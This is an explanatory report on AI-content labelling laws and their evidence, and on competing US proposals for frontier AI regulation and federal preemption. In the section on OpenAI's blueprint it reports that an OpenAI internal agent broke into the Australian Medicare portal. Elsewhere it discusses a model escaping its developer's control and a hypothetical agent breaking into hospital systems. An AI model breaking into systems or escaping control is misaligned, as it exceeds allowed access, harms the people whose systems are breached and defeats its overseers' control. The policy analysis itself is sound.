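Labelling laws work only if AI generators mark their output, platforms or users turn the marks into labels, and people respond sensibly to the labels. Researchers have audited generators and platforms to check the first two conditions and run experiments to test the third. The measure of success depends on the aim. A label might prevent deception, or just help people who would rather not watch AI-generated videos avoid them. A hidden mark can help investigators trace abuse even if no viewer sees a label.

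### Marks from the generators

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators before the EU duty began. They asked each for a picture of a PhD student and for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They found machine-readable marks in images from 19 generators (38 percent), although five of these marked only some of their images. Nine generators added a visible label, but five of those let users remove it with a setting or a paid plan.

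Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their images, compared with two of the ten models and apps on Hugging Face. Some developers of open models marked images on their own websites, but the marks were missing when others offered the same models.

The big tools now mark their output more reliably. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools in September 2026, and 15 of the files carried a machine-readable signal. This result is weak evidence about the small apps that accounted for most of the failures in 2025. The EU's grace period for older generators ended only on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to measure the effect of that change.

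China's rules have been in force for longer, but nobody has published a compliance rate. Beijing's internet regulator reported in September 2026 that 68 companies had labelled 597 billion items when generating them and over 800 million when distributing them, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026). We can't judge compliance from these totals without knowing how many items should have been labelled. The gap between the two figures doesn't prove that platforms are failing to label content, since much AI output never reaches a platform.

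Other evidence from China, however, shows labelling failures. In April 2026 the national regulator found that three ByteDance services had not properly implemented the labelling rules (Invezz, *China flags ByteDance platforms over AI content labelling violations*, 2026). The newsletter ocpl reported finding many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote in early June (*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, 2026). Platforms also wrongly flag human work, and some artists have begun to livestream their drawing to prove that they did it themselves. These spot checks and individual cases don't establish how often either error occurs.

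### What platforms do with marked files

In an upload test, a researcher posts AI-generated files and counts how many the platform labels. These files should be easy to label, because most carry marks that nobody has tried to remove. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) used a single video from OpenAI's Sora. Indicator ran a much larger test in October 2025 and repeated it in March 2026 for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

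| Test | What the testers uploaded | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, 2025 | One video, to eight platforms | One platform of eight |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33 percent |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos, to five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67 percent, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14 percent |
| Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files, in 59 uploads to four platforms | 61 percent overall: Instagram 82, YouTube 63, TikTok 59, X 41 |

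The tests used different files, so the table gives only a rough trend. Instagram has probably improved, though. In March it missed most images made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, while in September it labelled all five files from those companies.

The remaining failures seem to come more from neglect than from technical limits. In September, Instagram and X labelled both OpenAI files, but TikTok labelled neither. YouTube did not label the OpenAI video, although it had labelled all the OpenAI content in Indicator's March test, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026).

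Tracing abuse depends more on whether the hidden signals survive than on whether platforms display a label. All eight platforms in the Washington Post's test stripped the video's signed metadata. In September 2026, platforms still removed most metadata, but Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could generally detect their signals in files that had been uploaded and downloaded again. An investigator may therefore be able to link a picture to its generator even if the platform never labelled it.

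### Labels on ordinary posts

Real feeds also contain files that people have edited, copied or deliberately stripped of marks. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About half of the AI content on TikTok had a label. On Instagram the share was 23 percent, based on only 13 AI posts.

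Misleading posts are labelled less often. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) found a visible label on only 16.5 percent of the misinformation with AI-generated images or video. Fact-checkers in four EU countries reviewed posts from October 2025 on six platforms, and widely viewed posts were more likely to be sampled. One unlabelled YouTube video with 61,700 views showed an AI-generated "Dr. Isabela Navarro" in a white coat claiming that honey raises testosterone.

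Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues collected posts in late August 2026, after the EU rules took effect, and checked a random sample of 500 by hand. Among 400 posts found with keywords such as "war" and "migrants", they identified 43 deepfakes, and 14 of those (33 percent) had a platform label. With so few deepfakes, the true share could plausibly be between about 20 and 47 percent. The checkers counted only content with clear signs of fabrication, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Some posts also dated from before August, and Article 50 puts no labelling duty on platforms, so the 33 percent figure does not measure legal compliance.

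Labels were much more common on posts found with keywords such as "madewithai", presumably because people who are open about using AI are more likely to label their posts and less likely to remove the marks. The labels help viewers who want to avoid AI content, but they do little against deception because they are least common on posts that may be meant to deceive.

The people who posted the content added about 40 percent of the labels on Instagram and TikTok. Some studies reviewed by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues find that labelled posts get less engagement, which gives creators a reason not to declare their use of AI. Even when they do declare it, the post may not look labelled, because four in ten of Instagram's labels appeared only in the post's description.

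### Belief and persuasion

When people do see a label, they generally understand it. *It Works When It Works*, a study of political images, found that labels made people think humans had been less involved in creating an image, whether or not AI had made it. The labels did not change how true people thought the images were or whether they intended to engage with them. This supports labelling as a way to inform choice, provided the labels are accurate, because viewers will also believe a label applied to a genuine photograph by mistake.

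Knowing that AI wrote an argument may not make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by an OpenAI model in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about the author.

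The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). If the label weakened the messages at all, it probably reduced their effect by less than a fifth. Nearly all participants who saw the label believed it, so they had not overlooked it.

This is strong evidence against relying on labels to weaken mass-produced political persuasion. It is weaker evidence about deception, because the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages and so did not test labels on false claims. Calling the model "expert" may also have made the label more flattering than a plain "AI-generated" notice.

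*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a UK probability sample, found that an AI label made a text seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy it described, but did not significantly change support for that policy. People can apparently consider a text less accurate because it came from AI and still accept its argument.

### The penalty for true content

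A label describes how an image was made, but viewers may also treat it as evidence about whether the accompanying claim is true. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* tested this in two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels made AI images seem less authentic, as intended, but they also made people less likely to believe or want to share the posts, even when the claims were true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) likewise found that people believed true claims less when the claims appeared with a labelled AI image.

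Suppose people believe 70 percent of true posts and 40 percent of false ones, and AI labels lower both figures by ten points. People would then believe fewer false posts, but they would be no better at telling true from false, because the gap would still be 30 points. A health agency that illustrates sound advice with a labelled AI image would lose as much trust as a fraudster whose post carries the same label.

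The Debrief reported an experiment with over 400 people in which AI labels made false posts about science more credible and correct ones less credible. That result conflicts with the larger studies, so it needs repeating before anyone bases a law on it.

Labels should help most when the deception is about where the content came from. The claim about honey would be just as false from a real doctor, but viewers trusted "Dr. Navarro" partly because she seemed to be a doctor, and a label would have shown that she was synthetic.

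### The implied truth effect

Putting warnings on only some posts can also lead people to infer that the rest have passed a check. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) calls this the implied truth effect and notes that it persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

The evidence for AI labels is mixed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, while *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of this effect. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, people were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images when other posts had AI labels. Better AI detection would not prevent this, because those images were correctly left unlabelled.

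For unlabelled AI fakes, the damage depends on how many fakes the platform misses. Let c be the share of fakes with a label, d the number of points by which a label lowers belief in a fake, and s the number of points by which a missing label raises it. Average belief in fakes then changes by

(1 − c)s − cd

Suppose a share c of fakes is labelled, a label lowers belief in a fake by d, and the absence of a label raises it by s. Labelling then reduces belief in fakes overall only if s is smaller than cd / (1 − c). At the 33 percent coverage that Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues found for deepfakes, s must be less than about half of d. At Science Feedback's 16.5 percent, it must be less than about a fifth of d. Even a modest implied truth effect could therefore cancel the benefit when coverage is low. However, unlabelled genuine photographs also gain credibility, a benefit this calculation leaves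 out.

### "Made with AI" or "may mislead"

A process label states how content was made, while a harm label warns that it may mislead. Credibility warnings on disputed posts resemble harm labels. According to research reviewed in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, these warnings make the posts seem less accurate and reduce people's intention to share them. The effects are modest and depend on the warning's wording and on whether people trust its source. Process labels reduced willingness to share in only some of the experiments above. These studies used different posts, so they don't show which kind of label works better.

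In principle, a harm label is better for preventing deception, because it addresses the claim and not just the origin of the picture. But somebody has to decide which posts deserve a warning. Software can add "made with AI" after reading a file's metadata, but no watermark shows whether a claim is true. A compulsory warning would also be harder to defend in an American court than a factual statement about origin.

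A label's wording can blur the distinction. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* reviews earlier research by Epstein and colleagues, which found that people correctly associated "AI generated" with AI content but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. The EU's label is built around the letters "AI", so it doesn't imply an intent to mislead. It is better suited to informing choice than to stopping a false story from spreading.

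### From experiments to real feeds

Most of these experiments asked people questions about a post immediately after showing it to them. Someone scrolling through a feed may never notice a small label or open a description to find one. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) came somewhat closer to ordinary behaviour by measuring whether 2,870 UK adults wanted a news outlet's newsletter. It paired the same article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image, with or without a credit or label. Average demand barely changed, and many participants could not recall where the picture came from.

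Stated intentions to share are also a poor measure of actual sharing, which depends on friends, habits and what the platform recommends. A short experiment can't show what happens after a person has seen thousands of labels. That person might learn to ignore labels, or rely on them so heavily that an unlabelled fake becomes more convincing. Attitudes to AI are also changing, and Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in July 2024.

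A platform could measure how a label affects sharing by showing it to a random half of the users who see a post, then comparing how often each half shares the post. Comparing labelled posts with unlabelled ones would not isolate the label's effect, because people who declare their use of AI differ from those who hide it. Outside researchers can't run the randomised experiment. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues could not even use the platforms' official research tools for their audit, because the data didn't show which posts had AI labels.

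## What AI companies have proposed, and how lawmakers responded

The large AI companies promised to mark their output before any law required it. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to protect model weights, report publicly on what their models could do, and have new models tested before release, partly by outside experts. They also agreed to develop watermarks or provenance records for AI-generated sound and pictures, and a tool for checking whether a company's own system had made a file. Eight more companies, including Adobe, Nvidia and Stability AI, joined that September.

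The promise to mark AI-generated content excluded text and set no deadline. It covered only systems that a company released after its watermark was ready, and no authority could penalize a company that never finished one. The audit by Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig showed that by 2025 most companies that ran their own image models marked their images. However, the promise did not bind people who offered open models.

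Since then the companies have concentrated on frontier models, and labelling barely appears in their proposals to Congress.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes "reverse federalism", the company's term for Congress copying rules that states have tried first. OpenAI thinks the laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois now have enough in common for Congress to do this. Companies would assess severe risks, publish frameworks and transparency reports, hire an annual compliance auditor, report incidents, secure unreleased weights and protect whistleblowers. Congress would then preempt state laws on the same risks, but states could still legislate on matters such as youth protection and the environment.

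OpenAI would add a compulsory test by CAISI before the most capable models are released. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards within a deadline set by statute, then recommend changes. It could not block the release, but the developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed the deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

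Testing can still put some pressure on companies even if CAISI cannot block a release. If a company released a model against CAISI's published advice and the model then caused a disaster, victims could cite that advice as strong evidence of negligence. This would matter only if companies could be held liable. OpenAI says they should not get blanket protection from lawsuits over severe harms, but it doesn't specify a standard of care or the size of any fine.

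The blueprint also calls for periodic assessments by CAISI-certified firms. These firms would first measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and examine how companies use powerful models internally. Federal agencies would stop using frontier models that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) points out that OpenAI wants a civilian office in charge, whereas the president chose the National Security Agency in an order the same week.

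The Institute for Security and Technology, which annotated the blueprint provision by provision, sees the main danger as a period in which the state laws are gone and the federal system cannot yet work. Preemption can take effect as soon as a bill passes, but the certified assessors and the methods for measuring self-improvement or loss of control do not exist yet. The Institute also notes that the compulsory test binds companies only as far as CAISI has the staff to finish on time. OpenAI acknowledges the staffing problem and wants CAISI to build expertise before testing becomes compulsory, but it does not ask Congress for the obvious remedy of delaying preemption until then.

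The duty to report incidents in OpenAI's blueprint covers "deployed models". Seventeen days after OpenAI published the blueprint, one of the company's internal agents broke into the Australian Medicare portal. The blueprint would have required a report of that incident only if "deployed" includes use inside the company.

### Anthropic's move from disclosure to blocking

In June 2025, the Senate was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a national transparency standard instead. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* described the company's opposition to the ban as unusual when most technology companies were staying close to the White House. That September, Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53, saying that it would have preferred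 federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them.

By June 2026 Anthropic no longer thought disclosure was enough. Its framework, released eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, would require developers to report regularly on their overall risk and to have at least one qualified outside evaluator publish a review of their tests. Developers would also have to secure their whole development environment, including against their own staff. The government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

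Anthropic wanted federal law to override state laws only if it was at least as strong as this framework, and only on the safety functions it covered. The company also wanted safeguards against misuse of the blocking power, and accepted that lawmakers might start with something lighter.

The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* called the timing deliberate. Anthropic was preparing to go public and was fighting the Pentagon in court. Two days after Anthropic published the framework, the Commerce Department's export-control letter took its newest models offline.

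### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and several penalties left blank. The text never names Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, has since said that Anthropic shared the draft with a few congressional offices.

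Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make the Commerce Department the regulator of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. An outside evaluator would assess these models every 180 days. Evaluators would have to register with the department and report any imminent risk to it within 72 hours, but they would not need a licence. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

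To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to go to a federal court in Washington and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds for casualties and damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

Safety groups objected to nearly every part of this, including the lack of licensing. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would face some of the same temptation, since their clients also choose them, but the government could revoke their licences. Anthropic's draft would not let Commerce set standards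 for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", criticized its instructions to the court. The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model running. Suppose a suspension would cost the developer $500 million, and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $100 billion in damage over the same 45 days. The expected damage is $1 billion, twice the cost of the suspension. Commerce has to prove the danger first, so a judge would hardly ignore it. But a 1 in 100 chance might not count as "imminent", in which case the judge would never compare the harms.

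Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

### Anthropic's reply and the November principles

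Anthropic first defended the draft as "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) reproduces a fuller reply from Cimino, who said Anthropic would rewrite the preemption language to make clear that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down its models. Cimino also agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds taken from California law.

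He conceded less on blocking models. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so a court should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that the government never uses the power. He compared the procedure to emergency court orders in workplace safety. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, replied that workplace dangers are ordinary and mistakes can be corrected, and that officials should be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue afterwards.

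Cimino's comparison with American workplace law shows that a court procedure need not be slow, because that law lets a judge issue a temporary order without first hearing the employer. A judge on call could act within hours. However, Mowshowitz notes that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company, so Commerce could find it very hard to build a separate case that meets the burden of proof.

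It is also unclear how far the draft would have protected Anthropic from another action like the one Commerce took in June. Stanciuc reports that it would bar every other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would not affect national security powers, including the export controls that Commerce used then.

The company's position moved again on 30 November, six weeks after the leak, when Amodei outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the pace of AI development generally. Lifland quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block internal training as well as releases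 through a defined administrative process. Amodei wrote that complying with federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits, and that the law should be mainly a floor that states could exceed. Mowshowitz welcomed the passage on states in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

The essay reverses the leaked draft's position on licensing and most of its position on state law, and it no longer proposes blocking through a court order. But it is an essay, not a bill, so Anthropic has yet to show how it would write these ideas into law.

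The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait on its own. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks if Anthropic continued it. Both figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. Lifland supports the idea but wants a much longer slowdown, backed by an agreement with China.

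### Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and the investors

The other large developers' views are clearer from what they have signed and opposed. All of them except Meta take part in CAISI's voluntary tests. Google and Microsoft also signed the EU's code for general-purpose AI, which Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation.

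In September 2026, Anthropic supported a Massachusetts proposal that OpenAI and Google opposed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. It would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models for catastrophic risks. In its blueprint, OpenAI also calls for periodic outside assessments, but under federal standards that CAISI would write first. OpenAI might fairly object that assessments every four months would start before the methods for doing them exist. Unless it makes such an argument, it appears to support outside assessments only where they won't happen soon.

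Some investors and trade groups oppose new duties more generally. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's American Innovators Network and other technology groups fought the Illinois audit law, SB 315, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. In New York, the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities founded by Meta and IBM, ran advertisements against the RAISE Act in late 2025.

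Bloomberg Government's *Cruz AI Bill Takes Shape With Light-Touch Policy Backed by Tech* (2025) described a draft by Senator Ted Cruz that would have waived federal regulations for companies while they tested AI products. The article named Meta, OpenAI and Amazon among the likely beneficiaries. A year later, Cruz was negotiating a bill that would require developers to prevent catastrophes.

### The proposals beside the FRONTIER Act

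| | OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's leaked draft, September 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The "most capable" models; no figures | Over 10^25 operations, plus a revenue or spending test | Over 10^25 operations, with a $500 million revenue test | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties by revenue and spending |
| Who sets standards | CAISI | Government and industry, for evaluators | No one, for evaluators | Under Secretary of Commerce |
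| Who checks | CAISI, annual auditors and certified assessors | At least one qualified evaluator | Registered, unlicensed evaluators every 180 days | Annual auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest firms |
| Who can stop a model | Only the developer | The government | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Secretary of Commerce |
| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences"; no figures | Tied to global revenue, rising with repetition | Partly blank | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order |
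| State law | Preempted on frontier safety | Preempted only by an equally strong law | Preempted on disclosure, incident reports and evaluation | No new state duties of the same kind |
| Labelling | Not among the listed duties | Not among the listed duties | None reported | Left to the June House draft, which proposed voluntary standards |

Anthropic's leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act both start with a 45-day period, but they differ on the first hours of an emergency. If an AI agent began breaking into hospital computer systems on a Friday night, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop it by serving an order, with a hearing for the developer later. Under Anthropic's draft, the agent could lawfully keep running until a judge agreed to stop it. Requiring a judge's agreement first would better protect companies from an official with a grudge, but would leave the hospitals less protected.

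### Tracing the companies' influence

Endorsements are the easiest form of company influence to document. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which passed the Illinois House unanimously. Transformer infers from the endorsements that frontier companies do not expect the law to be onerous. Their support may have made the vote easier, but since the House was unanimous, the bill would have passed without it.

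In New York, industry groups campaigned against the RAISE Act while Governor Hochul negotiated a weaker version. The lobbying may have persuaded her, or she may just have wanted to match California.

Parts of the FRONTIER Act resemble the companies' proposals. Its separate compliance audit, which the June draft lacked, matches the one in OpenAI's blueprint, but Illinois had already written the same kind of audit into its own bill. Anthropic asked for a power to block models six weeks before the FRONTIER Act appeared. The Act includes such a power, but the attack on Hugging Face in the meantime would have been reason enough to add it. The sponsors ignored OpenAI's main request, the compulsory CAISI test. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour had all opposed the June draft,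 so no side had simply dictated it.

Election money has mostly favoured lighter regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which backs candidates who want AI safety rules. Leading the Future, a political committee on the other side, planned to spend $125 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Its funders include Andreessen Horowitz and, in a personal capacity, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee's first declared target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Candidates could see from this that sponsoring a safety bill might bring well-funded opposition, even though OpenAI as a company says it wants such laws.

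The most direct claim of company influence is a Punchbowl report, relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*, that disagreements with Anthropic put the three senators' bill on hold shortly before they were due to propose it. If the report, which relies on unnamed sources, is right, Anthropic had something close to a veto over the talks. The leaked draft offers a clue to what Anthropic wanted, since it was last edited on the day the press reported that the talks had stalled, and both it and the senators' bill involve federal courts in blocking models. It doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted the senators' bill to be stronger or weaker.

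### Self-interest and expertise

Each company's proposals fit its commercial position. OpenAI would get one rulebook instead of many, a test it could not fail, and a federal market closed to unevaluated models, which could include cheap foreign rivals. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about the blueprint's focus on catastrophe. The focus is defensible because catastrophes are the worst harms, but it conveniently leaves out the privacy, fraud and discrimination rules that would burden a product business every day.

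Anthropic already works with outside evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost competitors. Its draft bill would also restrain officials who had recently withdrawn its products. Google's opposition in Massachusetts saves it the cost of three evaluations a year. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in start-ups that may one day cross the thresholds.

The same facts can support a more charitable reading of each position. OpenAI has worked with CAISI and knows how few staff it has, so its warning against giving CAISI a veto too early deserves attention. Anthropic has seen how an emergency power works without published reasons or a judge's involvement. Google may know better than a state legislature how few people can assess a frontier model three times a year. Investors see the costs of regulation to new firms before regulators do.

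Lawmakers can therefore check most of the arguments without knowing the companies' motives. They can count CAISI's staff, ask evaluators how long an assessment takes, and read the June Commerce letter. The companies' requests are most informative when they run against the companies' own interests. Anthropic's proposal to tie fines to global revenue and OpenAI's refusal of a blanket safe harbour both do this, but they are among the least developed ideas.

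## State, federal and national governments: who sets the rules

OpenAI wants Congress to replace the states' frontier AI laws, while Anthropic's latest proposals would mostly let states go further than federal law. Federal preemption can do either. If federal law sets only a floor, states may add stricter rules but can't excuse a company from the federal ones. If it also sets a ceiling, it displaces stricter state rules as well as weaker ones.

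If Congress passed a frontier law that did not require audits, Illinois's annual audit would survive under a floor but not under a ceiling that extended to audits. If Congress required its own audit, as the FRONTIER Act would, fewer companies could avoid audits under a ceiling, but some still could. For example, Illinois would require a frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $300 million in annual AI spending to hire an auditor from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would not, because the company would have spent $900 million over 36 months, just short of the bill's $1 billion minimum. Under a ceiling, no law would require an audit of that company.

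Even without a preemption clause, federal law can override a state law if a company can't obey both or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Courts decide such cases one at a time, so companies that want certainty ask for an express clause.

### The failed moratorium and the December order

In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with almost no federal rules to replace them. Backers of the provision, which was part of that year's budget package, first proposed a ten-year ban and later offered five years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

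President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains that states with AI laws deemed "onerous" would also lose access to part of the federal broadband money.

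The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, and two Supreme Court cases about California pork suggest that this is much harder when Congress has not barred states from regulating the subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Court struck down a California sales ban because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which a federal statute already barred states from doing. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the producers had no such statute to rely on, so they argued that a different California sales ban burdened farmers in other states, and they lost. A claim that SB 53 burdens the national AI market would look more like the second case.

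The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which mainly concerned discrimination by automated systems. Colorado replaced the Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a law based largely on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado had already postponed the original Act in 2025, so they were probably not the only cause.

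In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the Commission has no authority to preempt state law. The Commission's theory also fits the frontier laws poorly, because the December order asked it to address state laws that make companies alter a model's truthful answers, while the frontier laws mostly require documents, reports and audits. Nobody appears to have filed a comparable suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, though two of those laws have yet to take effect.

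### The three-year freeze

The White House asked Congress on 20 March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The draft Great American AI Act, released that June, offered a federal framework in exchange for a three-year freeze on any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still enforce general laws and regulate what happens after a model is deployed.

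Readers of the draft disagreed about how much state law it would override. The Washington Examiner reported that it would not override the state frontier AI laws, but the Future of Privacy Forum expected it to affect those laws most. Some commentators thought it would displace only those laws, but the office of Representative Trahan, one of the sponsors, said it would also override the watermarking part of California's SB 942.

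In *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis for the legal think tank Institute for Law and AI, Bullock (2026) expects courts to read the freeze broadly. The draft defines development to include training, fine-tuning and testing before release. Courts applying similar clauses have looked at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did with the slaughterhouses, so a state could not avoid the freeze by presenting a training rule as a rule about sales.

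On that reading, the freeze would almost certainly block both Colorado's replacement law and a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also block child-safety rules for chatbots, if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock worries most about laws that states have not written yet. The freeze would cover roughly 2027 to 2029, when more capable models might lead legislatures to pass rules that were politically impossible in 2026.

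### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act replaced the broad temporary freeze with a narrower but permanent limit on state rules. Section 9 of the bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, third-party audits, and incident reporting. States keep their generally applicable laws, rules for people and companies that use AI systems, protections for minors, and control over their own purchasing. Trahan's office says the bill now has the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group whose main objection to the June draft had been its preemption clause.

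The word "new" makes the clause ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53 predates the federal bill and therefore imposes nothing new. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets, so the sponsors clearly intend the clause to cover existing laws. The ban on enforcing such laws, as well as adopting them, supports this reading. But a court would start with the bill's words, and Congress could avoid the argument by naming the three laws in the text.

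Section 9 also leaves states more room to regulate than its critics suggest. States could still require developers to confine experimental models or build a way to shut them down, because such rules are not disclosures, audits or incident reports. Much of the safety plan that California's government published in November could therefore survive, although the state could not require outsiders to test the models or verify the shutdown plans. Nor could a state create a licensing system for catastrophic risk, because the audit provision covers any approval that a developer needs before training or releasing a model.

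In other places the clause may block too much. Its definition of a developer includes any company that trains or owns an AI model, however small, and its incident-reporting part covers "safety or security incidents", not only catastrophic ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation fears that courts could apply the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. For example, if a state required developers of medical chatbots to report dangerous advice, a developer could argue that section 9 forbids the rule. The state could point to the provision's heading, which refers to "frontier AI", but a clearer definition would be safer. If the developer won, the dangerous advice might not be reported to anyone, since the federal reporting duty applies only to developers of frontier models.

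Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that the preemption has no end date. It would start before any federal audits. Congress could close that gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is working.

### The November proposals

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, which would now set a minimum standard for state laws rather than a maximum. It would override state laws that are less protective than the federal Act and leave more protective ones in force. The SAFE AI Act outline, published the same day, also describes a federal minimum. Its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

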